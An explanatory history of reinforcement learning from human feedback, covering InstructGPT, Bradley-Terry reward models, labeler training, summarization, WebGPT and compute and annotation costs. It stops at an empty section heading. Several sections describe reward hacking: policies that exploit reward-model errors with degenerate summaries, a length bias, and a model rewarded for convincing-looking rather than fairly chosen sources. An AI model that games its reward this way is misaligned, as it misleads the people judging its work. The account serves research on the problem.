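# Reinforcement learning from human comparisons: InstructGPT, its successors, and what they cost in computing and annotation

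## Background: language models, comparisons and rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgments of its output. For language models, these judgments are mostly comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Researchers first showed that the method worked in 2017, on video games and simulated robots. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and called the result InstructGPT. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) still describes RLHF as the dominant way of tuning language models to human preferences. Both the computation and the working time of the people who judge the responses cost money.

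### Why a base model does not follow instructions

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word is split into several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, appends it and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The largest GPT-3 model has 174.6 billion parameters.

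Pretraining sets the model's parameters. The training program feeds the model existing text, checks how much probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to raise that probability. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens this way, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to continue text.

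Predicting text is different from answering a request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) includes a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 returned a list of similar requests, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and continuing with relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible prediction, because a request like that on the web could well appear in a list of similar ones. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

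Users could get around the problem by writing the prompt so that an answer was the most likely continuation, for instance by typing a few questions with good answers before the real question. This often worked, which suggests that the base model already had much of the ability but did not use it reliably. OpenAI likewise described its tuning as unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had, because the tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining.

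### Demonstrations, ratings and comparisons

The direct way to show a base model what a good response looks like is to have someone write one. A paid worker, called a labeler, receives a prompt and writes the response that the model should have given. This response is called a demonstration. A model can train on it much as it trained on web text, by learning to predict its tokens, so every word is a usable example. But the labeler has to be able to write a good answer, and a model that imitates labelers gets no signal about which of their habits to leave out.

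A labeler can also judge responses that the model wrote, either by rating each one separately, say from 1 to 5, or by comparing two side by side. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that common practice is to train on relative judgments and keep ratings as supplementary data. A comparison can look like a rating on the labeler's screen, because the labeler may answer on a five-step scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used eight steps to rule out ties, then discarded the strength of the preference and trained only on which response had won. Ratings can also be turned into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one. If a labeler ranks several responses, the ranking gives a comparison for every pair, so four responses give six comparisons.

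The argument for using comparisons instead of demonstrations is that people can often recognize good behavior they cannot produce. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of robots with many joints and nonhuman bodies. It is hard to show such a robot how to move, but a person can easily watch two short clips and pick the better movement. Lambert makes the same claim about text and extends it to AI models that judge in place of people.

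The argument against ratings is that labelers apply them inconsistently. One labeler may give a 4 where another gives a 3, and the same labeler's standard may drift over an afternoon. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed in 1927 that people discriminate between two stimuli more reliably than they assign a value to one alone. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this claim with 51 practicing lawyers and 30 legal tasks. For each task, a language model wrote responses at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers scored responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria, on some tasks and compared them in pairs on others. Pooled across the lawyers, the comparisons gave an order that correlated 0.908 with the intended one, where 1 is a perfect match, while the order from the rubric scores correlated 0.150. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison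 and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score.

Those figures somewhat overstate the advantage of comparisons. The better responses were usually longer, and when Yang and colleagues had returning lawyers judge 300 pairs with the lengths reversed, they estimated that about two thirds of the above-chance preference for the better response was associated with length. Length may be part of quality in legal work, or the lawyers may have used it as a shortcut, which would also help explain their speed. Comparisons were also tested against a detailed checklist, and a plain 1-to-5 rating would have been quicker than that. Even here, a single comparison favored the response of higher intended quality only 66.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The good ordering came from pooling about 50 comparisons per task.

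*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) identifies long factual answers, advanced code and mathematics as especially hard to compare. A judge comparing two pages dense with facts can easily miss the one false statement and choose the better-written page. Recognizing a good answer to such tasks takes nearly as much knowledge as writing one, so qualified labelers cost more.

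A comparison shows only which response the annotator preferred. Lambert points out that the preferred response need not be correct, since both may be wrong. Anyone who wants a score for each response has to infer it from many such comparisons.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard tool for the reconstruction is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every response a score, and write *a* for the score of response A and *b* for that of B. The model sets the probability that a labeler prefers A at

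$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{a}$ gives the second form, which is the logistic function of the difference *a* − *b*. This function is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When the difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.368, so the probability is 1/1.368, or about 0.73.

| Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Probability that A wins |
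|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 27% |
| 101 | 100 | 1 | 73% |

The last row gives the same probability as the second because adding 100 to both scores multiplies every term of the fraction by $e^{100}$, which cancels, so only the difference between the scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two ratings estimates who will win and the level of the ratings is a convention. A score of 5 means nothing on its own. It does not even show that a response is better than one that scored 4 on another prompt, because labelers compare responses to the same prompt, and adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt would leave every prediction unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore recommends checking a reward model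 on comparisons held back from training, and on the behavior it leads to, rather than reading its raw scores as a measure of worth.

In practice, the formula is used in reverse, to estimate unknown scores from known comparisons. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It minimizes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the preferred response was already one point ahead, 1.31 if it was one point behind, and 2.13 if it was two points behind, so confident mistakes change the scores most. A reward model is a neural network that computes these scores from the text. It uses the same parameters for every response, so it can also score responses that no person has read.

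The formula also predicts roughly how often people will contradict themselves. Someone who picks A with a probability of 73% on each occasion, independently, makes the same choice twice only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). If the probability is 88%, the figure is 79%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side 58.6% of the time when they had first found one response slightly better, and 73.9% of the time when they had found it much better. With so few people the result is only suggestive, but it fits the Bradley-Terry prediction that a single judgment is less reliable when the two responses are closer in quality.

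The model is a crude theory of human judgment. It assumes that one number per response is enough. If half the labelers strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the best fit gives A and B equal scores, just as it would if every labeler were indifferent. The model also implies that labelers almost never err when the gap between scores is large, but tired people comparing hundreds of pairs do. Christiano and colleagues addressed this second problem by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a workable approximation rather than a claim that human values are a single number, which seems right.

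### Policies, rewards and the three stages

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions that brought high rewards become more probable. The rule it uses to choose an action in each situation is called the policy. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The reward usually arrives once, when the response is complete. The training program samples responses from the model and adjusts its parameters to make responses with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. Because the model learns from grades on its own responses instead of imitating someone else's, it can in principle learn to write better responses than any labeler could.

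Christiano and colleagues trained systems that needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and judged it prohibitively expensive to have a person supply the reward throughout. So they collected a limited number of human comparisons, fitted a reward model to them, and used that model to supply the rewards. Nearly all the later work in this history depends on replacing the person with a reward model. This allows much more training from the same amount of human judgment, but the policy is now trained to score well on a network's imitation of that judgment, and it can learn to exploit the network's errors.

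InstructGPT's training has three stages. First, labelers write demonstrations, and supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to imitate them. Second, labelers compare several of the fine-tuned model's responses to each prompt, and a reward model is trained on these comparisons. Third, reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues note that the second and third stages can be repeated, with new comparisons of the improved policy's responses each time.

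### Measuring computation and people's time

Each stage uses computation, and the usual unit for large amounts of it is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 operations. OpenAI used the unit in 2018 to compare famous training runs in a post now titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. In a passage that the research group AI Impacts quotes, OpenAI likened the unit to the kilowatt-hour. Both units measure quantity rather than price, so the same training run gets cheaper as chips improve, but its size in petaflop/s-days doesn't change.

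Training GPT-3 takes about 6 operations per parameter per token: 2 to compute the prediction and 4 to work out the adjustments to the parameters. With 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that comes to 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The version with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, took 27.5 petaflop/s-days, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, needed about 0.006. Reinforcement learning takes more computing per response than imitation does because the policy first has to generate the response, at 2 operations per parameter per token, and the reward model has to process it, before any training on it begins.

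Human time has no such standard unit, because what people produce in an hour varies widely. The contractors who compared one- or two-second video clips for Christiano and colleagues needed 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment spent 242 hours on about 3,000 judgments. Yang and colleagues valued that time at 1,000 dollars an hour for lawyers at large firms and 125 dollars an hour for lawyers recruited through a data company. The total was about 48,500 dollars, or about 16 dollars a judgment.

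Who should do the judging depends on the purpose of the judgments, and Coyne distinguishes three. Labelers may extend the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to decide, and then the company should hire people who reliably answer as it would. They may provide evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, which calls for experts when the question is difficult. Or they may have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system behaves. In that case the company needs a representative sample and should not drop labelers who disagree with it.

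## 2017–2021: Comparisons train game players, then summarizers

### Robots and Atari games

The first experiments relied on judgments that almost anyone could make. Christiano and colleagues picked 15 tasks that already had a numerical reward and hid that reward from the program, so that it could learn the goal only from people comparing clips. Eight tasks used simulated robots, with goals such as moving a one-legged hopper to the right or keeping a pendulum upright. The other seven were Atari video games with the score blacked out. The researchers could later use the hidden rewards to measure how well each policy had done.

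The policy and the reward model trained at the same time, while labelers continued to make comparisons. The reward model averaged the predictions of three networks. The program sent labelers the pairs from a large pool on which the networks disagreed most, because the researchers expected those answers to be the most informative, although random pairs worked better on some tasks. Labelers received short instructions. For the Atari games, the researchers had them play for five minutes first, because a two-second clip makes little sense to someone who doesn't know the rules.

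On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons per task brought the policy close to one trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results varied. On Enduro, a driving game, the policy beat the same algorithm trained on the real score. An untrained policy almost never overtakes a car by accident, so it learns little from the real score, while the labelers rewarded any progress toward overtaking. On Qbert the policy never finished the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Each result with human labelers came from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

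The researchers also tried behaviors for which no reward existed. They taught the hopper to do backflips and land upright with 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour. The method was meant for tasks like this, because a formula for a good backflip would be hard to write.

When the program collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the reward model was trained only on a beginner's play, and its scores for better play were unreliable. On Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, so rallies went on forever. Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's behavior throughout training prevented this, and later projects had to decide how often to do so.

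Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari game cost about $25, for a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor (GPU). Five hours of labeling at the US minimum wage cost about $36, or less than a cent per comparison. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost nearly as much as labor. The two costs were close because each judgment took only a few seconds.

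### GPT-2 learns to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI moved the method from clips to text. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, provided the labelers. Labelers picked the best of four responses to each prompt, which saved time because they read the prompt only once. The researchers had earlier asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but labelers' scores drifted as the policy changed.

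In the easier tasks, which concerned style, the model continued a passage of fiction and labelers picked either the happiest continuation or the most vividly descriptive one. With 5,000 labels for each style, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 labels made no clear difference. During training the model wrote two million continuations, or 400 for each of the 5,000 labels, and the reward model scored all of them.

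Nothing in a reward for happy text requires the text to make sense. In a test with no restraint on the policy, GPT-2 ended up writing strings of excited nonsense. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for response *y* to prompt *x*, and π and ρ are the probabilities that the policy and the original model, respectively, assign to that response. If the policy becomes 1,000 times likelier than the original model to write some response, the logarithm is 6.9, and with β set to 0.1 the deduction is 0.69. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, in nats, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. They trained the policy with proximal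 policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each change to the policy small.

A coding error accidentally showed what the penalty does. It flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model was trained to produce the text labelers liked least, but its writing stayed fluent. The researchers had told labelers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and the model soon wrote only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The team was asleep during training and discovered the problem after the run had finished.

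Summarization was harder. The team collected 60,000 labels each for news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and for posts from the discussion site Reddit. Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read", which researchers can compare with a model's summary. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to these human ones 96% of the time, and to the news outlets' own summaries 84% of the time.

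Those numbers are too good for a model of that size, and they were that good because the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts whole from the source, and 98% in its summaries of news articles. It showed some skill in choosing what to copy, skipping greetings and other empty openings, but labelers slightly preferred the even simpler method of taking the first three sentences of the text.

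The instructions help to explain this. Ziegler and colleagues had told labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries and had said nothing against copying. A small model that paraphrases makes many mistakes, such as swapping two people's names, while a sentence lifted from the article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind for accuracy themselves:

| How the model was trained | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news | Preferred to first three sentences, Reddit | Preferred to first three sentences, news |
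|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 45% | 40% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then labels | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 25% | 15% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 3% | 11% |

The labelers' preferences match the accuracy ranking in the table, so they may simply have been following their instructions. Ziegler and colleagues thought the instructions couldn't fully explain this, because labelers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. They suspected that labelers were checking only whether a summary copied the text, which is much quicker than checking whether it is accurate.

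The labelers judged responses differently from how Ziegler and colleagues intended. Two of the researchers picked the same best response out of four about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeler did so only about 40% of the time. Guessing would have produced 25% agreement. The team noticed late because labels went into the reward model continuously as the policy trained. By the time Scale had identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The researchers planned to collect future labels in batches, with time to check each batch.

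### Training the labelers

In 2020 a largely overlapping team, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They used larger models built like GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, but spent much of their effort on the labelers. They trained the new policies only on Reddit posts, because the first three sentences of a news article are too hard to beat as a summary. From about three million posts they kept 123,169 in which the poster's own summary was 24 to 48 tokens long. More than half came from a relationship advice forum. The team used the posters' summaries as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and as the reference that the trained models had to beat, so it did not have to pay anyone to write summaries.

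The researchers and a few labelers first compared many summaries and argued over the cases where they differed. The researchers then wrote instructions that ranked capturing the essence of the post first, clarity second, and accuracy third, but they warned that there was no fixed rule for trading one against another. They recruited new labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. The new labelers received paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. To stay on, they had to meet a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers. They were paid by the hour, which removed one reason to rush, although the speed requirement still put some pressure on them.

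Before comparing two summaries, a labeler read each one without the post and wrote down what it seemed to say. This "naive interpretation" was meant to catch ambiguity. For example, one Reddit user's own summary mentions a password left on a work computer and a replacement who watches Netflix all day, but doesn't explain how they are connected. Someone who has read the post knows the connection and may not notice that it is missing.

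The labeler then read the post and rated the two summaries on a 9-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The researchers trained the reward model only on which summary won, but they used the confidence ratings to choose between reward models. For each labeler, they worked out the confidence level above which they could expect to agree with that person 80% of the time, and they used only comparisons above that level to make the choice.

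Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see which labelers disagreed and show them the cases on which they differed. Labelers discussed hard comparisons with the researchers in a chat room, and the researchers also held office hours and sometimes made video calls. They dismissed the labelers who performed worst. In most batches, the researchers repeated a standard comparison between the supervised model's summaries and the reference summaries to check whether labelers' preferences were changing over time, and found that they stayed about the same.

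### How good the labels were

The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons. On a subset that the researchers also judged, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points) and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points), so the difference may be due to chance. The previous year's gap between labelers and researchers had closed, and the remaining disagreement seems to have come mostly from the difficulty of the comparisons. When researchers discussed a comparison first, they agreed about 95% of the time. Agreement between researchers and labelers ranged from about 65%, for the weakest labelers on two summaries from the same policy, to about 85%, for the best labelers on the easiest pairs.

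Where Stiennon and colleagues had several labels for the same pair, taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If three labelers each matched the researchers 72% of the time on every pair, and erred independently, their majority would match 81% of the time. The shortfall suggests that labelers choose almost at random on some pairs, where adding a third opinion doesn't help. The team usually bought one label per comparison so that the same labor would cover more pairs. They did not test whether fewer, more reliable comparisons would have trained a better reward model.

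Their attempts to clean the data do favor quantity. Dropping comparisons that labelers had marked with low confidence made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the others didn't help. A later analysis of the same comparisons suggests a reason. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) looked at pairs that several people had judged, including one that split labelers 11 to 11 and another on which all 22 agreed. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons, chosen for high agreement, for low agreement, for a spread of both, or at random. The spread gave the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set did far worse than the rest. Near-unanimous pairs mostly teach obvious differences, so a reward model also needs some pairs that divide labelers, but those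 pairs alone are mostly noise. Because the sets were so small, the ranking of the top three is less certain than the low-agreement set's poor result.

### What the comparisons bought

The main result was that training on comparisons could make up for a model's smaller size. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate Reddit users' summaries, to the references 43% of the time. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the figure was around 70%. When labelers scored summaries from 1 to 7, they gave that policy's summaries the top score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the references.

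Length accounts for some of the policies' advantage, because they had learned to write close to the upper length limit and a longer summary can include more information. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the labelers' choices from each summary's length and the system that wrote it, then used it to estimate win rates at equal lengths. The larger policy's win rate fell to about 65%. At that size, length explained about a third of the advantage over supervised fine-tuning.

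Without further training, the Reddit policy could also summarize news. Its summaries scored 5.25 out of 7 on average, against 5.40 for a model of the same size trained on the newspapers' own summaries, and were little more than half as long. The first three sentences of the article scored 6.23, again beating the human-written summaries, which scored 5.54. This time the researchers looked into why, examining 20 cases where labelers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the newspaper summary left out a key point, often because the editor had assumed that the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 it contained facts that weren't in the article.

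So Ziegler's labelers had probably been at least partly right about the news articles. On Reddit posts, however, they had preferred the opening sentences to the human summary 97% of the time, whereas Stiennon's labelers rated simple copying poorly. Stiennon and colleagues had removed the shortest reference summaries, which were often bad, and this accounts for part of the reversal. The training of the labelers probably accounts for much of the rest.

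### Larger reward models or more comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on comparisons withheld from training by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8 points. At those rates, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would add roughly 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest would add about 11.

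Going from 32,000 to 64,000 comparisons means paying for another 32,000 to be labeled. A larger reward model needs a larger base model to start from, which a laboratory that pretrains models in several sizes already has. Such a laboratory could increase model size more easily than the number of comparisons, which is one reason these pipelines came to rely on large models.

On news articles, which it had never trained on, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). It was also sensitive to small changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person performed the action, the model scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

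The reward model was biased toward longer summaries, though. The researchers had people make small improvements to summaries and tested whether the model preferred the improved versions. When the edit shortened the summary, the model preferred the improved version less than two thirds of the time, compared with about 76% for people. It also preferred a post's title printed twice to the title printed once in about 42% of cases. A policy trained against such a model for a million summaries has many chances to learn to exploit these errors.

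### When more training makes summaries worse

Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of optimizing a policy more strongly against a reward model. They took an earlier version of their reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, and trained a series of policies against it with progressively weaker KL penalties, which allowed larger departures from the supervised model in exchange for a higher score. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

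With a strong penalty, the policies stayed close to the supervised model and improved on it. As the penalty weakened, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising, but the labelers' actual preference leveled off and then fell well below where it had begun. Toward the end, higher scores went with summaries that people judged worse. This is called overoptimization, and in 2022 other researchers fitted formulas to curves of this shape.

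The policy at the far end of the curve had moved about 250 nats from the supervised model, while the two policies behind the main results had moved 14 and 18. Its summary of a post by a man of 28 who wanted to take up gymnastics began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Nearly every summary it wrote contained three question marks in a row and some swearing, several repeated "postponees", and many ended with "pls halp", though they still roughly conveyed the gist of the post. Evidently these phrases received high scores from a reward model that had not been trained on anything like them, since no labeler had judged such a summary.

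Hand-written measures of quality fail in the same way, and sooner. ROUGE, the standard measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human reference. To compare it with the reward models, the researchers used best-of-*n*, which draws *n* summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy. Quality peaked at a smaller *n* and a much lower level when they selected summaries by ROUGE than when they used a reward model. A learned reward was therefore the better target, but optimizing a policy too strongly against it still lowered quality. The practical defenses were the KL penalty and new comparisons of the policy's latest outputs.

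### The cost, and the missing baseline

Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, compared with one GPU-day for an Atari game three years earlier. GPUs differ in speed, so a count of operations is more informative. The policy generated a million summaries of posts up to 512 tokens long. The training program went over each one four times, updating both the policy and a second network of the same size that PPO uses to estimate future rewards. At 6 operations per parameter per token, plus the operations needed to generate and score the summaries, the total is very roughly 2.4 petaflop/s-days. Pretraining a model of that size on 200 to 300 billion tokens takes about 90 to 140 petaflop/s-days, so reinforcement learning added around 2% to the computation.

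Labeling also took more human time. Stiennon and colleagues report that the training set required thousands of labeler hours and a good deal of their own time. If "thousands" means only two thousand, each comparison took just under two minutes on average, compared with 3 to 5 seconds for an Atari clip. At the wage Christiano and colleagues had assumed, two thousand hours would cost about $14,500, compared with $36 for the labeling in their work.

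This expense kept Stiennon and colleagues from testing comparisons fairly. A fair test would have one group of labelers spend a few thousand hours comparing summaries and another group spend the same time writing good ones, then train a model on each group's work. They judged the second half prohibitively expensive and left it out. Their supervised models instead imitated summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and for free, so the policy trained on comparisons had the advantage not only of learning from comparisons but also of thousands of hours of careful work by trained people.

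The result therefore shows that comparisons improve on imitating Reddit users. Anybody deciding how to spend a labeling budget also needs to know whether an hour spent comparing summaries is worth more than an hour spent writing them, and the result doesn't show that. The policy did beat the human references, but Reddit users wrote those, and trained labelers would have written better ones.

### Books

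In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarize whole novels. A labeler would need many hours to read a novel before judging one summary of it, so the researchers split up the task. The model summarized passages of about 600 tokens, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on up to a summary of the entire book. At each step, labelers judged the summary only against the passages or summaries it was made from. The researchers estimated that each judgment would have cost over 50 times as much if labelers had read whole books.

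The summaries included most of the important events but often read like lists. Labelers who had read the book gave a score of 6 out of 7 to just over 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model, and on average its summaries were far worse than human ones. Splitting the task also loses context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand, meaning for a dance, and the model, given only that passage, summarized it as a marriage proposal.

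For the short passages at the bottom level, Wu and colleagues tested whether adding comparisons helps more than adding the same number of demonstrations, a test Stiennon's team could not afford. The same trained labelers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons, and the policy had 6 billion parameters. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. When the data was doubled, a model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons were also three times faster to collect, so the mixture took about a third less labeler time.

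The first several thousand demonstrations were worth collecting, but after that the labelers' time was better used on comparisons. This evidence comes from one model size and one task, in which reading the passage takes much of the labelers' time whether they are writing or judging. Comparisons should have a larger advantage on tasks where writing a good answer takes much longer than recognizing one.

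### Answers from the web

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a task where answers are slow to judge. The researchers gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser in which it could search, follow links and quote passages, and trained it to answer questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Each answer cited the passages the model had quoted, largely to help the labelers, who had to decide only whether the sources supported a claim. Judging whether the claim was true might have taken an expert. The researchers acknowledged that this approach rewards a model for finding sources that look convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly.

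A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. At those rates, the 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons would have taken about 5,100 hours. There were 56 labelers, mostly graduates, and five of them supplied about half the data. Labelers could rate the trustworthiness of each source and mark every claim as supported or not, but only their final verdict was used in training, because adding the other information had not made the reward model noticeably more accurate. Labelers and researchers agreed on 74% of comparisons, about the same as for Reddit summaries.

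WebGPT's best system had 175 billion parameters and did not use reinforcement learning. A model trained to browse by imitating people wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. People preferred the chosen answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the imitation model's ordinary answers 68% of the time. With PPO training against the same reward model, the second figure was only 58%, and combining the two methods was little better than selection alone. The comparisons were clearly useful, but reinforcement learning was optional here. Skipping it saves computation in training but adds computation in use, since the system has to write and score 64 answers for each question.

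Nakano and colleagues found that adding comparisons improved a reward model more than adding parameters did, the reverse of Stiennon's result. Doubling the comparisons added about 1.8 points of accuracy, and doubling the parameters only about 0.4, although the trend for size was noisy. Their reward models were already larger, with up to 175 billion parameters, and had at most 16,000 comparisons to train on, a quarter of what the summarization project had. A plausible explanation is that doubling either one helps less the more of it a project already has. A team that already had the largest GPT-3 had to improve its reward model mainly by collecting more comparisons, which took ten minutes each.

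## Early 2022: How InstructGPT collected its rankings

OpenAI's earlier projects each dealt with one task, such as summarizing or answering questions, but its customers used GPT-3 in hundreds of applications through a paid service called the API. In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on that service. Ouyang and colleagues had trained them mainly on requests that customers had typed. About 40 labelers wrote and ranked the responses.

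### From a customer's request to a training prompt

One example in the paper is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. The researchers made this request up, but based it on real ones that customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models by hand.

Playground users sent their prompts to an early InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations and released in January 2021. Whenever users switched to this model, a message warned them that OpenAI might train later models on their prompts. Ouyang and colleagues left out the requests that customers' products sent to the API, because it was easier to get informed consent in the Playground. The prompts they kept therefore show what customers tried on a test page, which may differ from what their products later needed.

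The researchers removed near-duplicates by checking for prompts that began with the same long stretch of text, and they took at most 200 prompts from each user. OpenAI also had people delete personal information before a prompt entered the training set. The researchers put all of a user's prompts into the same split (training, validation or testing) because customers often send many variations on one prompt. If some had landed in training and others in testing, the test would partly have measured how well the model remembered that customer. The average customer contributed five or six prompts to each of the two larger training sets, which implies that each set drew on roughly 5,000 customers.

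Labelers sorted the prompts by use. Generating text, as in the bear story, made up 45.6%, followed by open questions (12.4%), brainstorming (11.2%) and chat (8.4%). Summarization, which much earlier work had studied, made up only 4.2%. Unlike classification, most of these requests have no answer key that a program could check responses against, so a person had to judge them. More than 96% of the prompts were in English.

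This supply of prompts depended on having a model that people would give instructions to. Users of plain GPT-3 rarely wrote instructions, so the labelers wrote the prompts for the first InstructGPT. They invented some freely. For others, they wrote an instruction with several worked examples, such as a request to identify the sentiment of a tweet, followed by tweets already marked positive or negative. They based the rest on the uses people had described when applying for access to the API. One labeler first rewrote those applications as general tasks so that the others could not identify the applicants.

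### Three sets of prompts

A prompt could go into one of three training sets:

| Used to train | Written by labelers | From customers | Total | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Policy, with PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The PPO prompts needed no labels because the reward model scored the policy's responses to them. For validation, labelers wrote demonstrations for another 1,653 prompts and ranked responses to another 17,887. Altogether they produced about 14,400 demonstrations and 51,000 rankings.

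The number of demonstrations makes that dataset look more varied than it was. If a labeler wrote an instruction with five worked examples, the researchers could turn it into five training prompts, each asking for one of the answers and showing the other four. The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens for the labelers' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. They totaled about 620,000 tokens, compared with the 300 billion used to pretrain GPT-3.

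### Choosing the labelers

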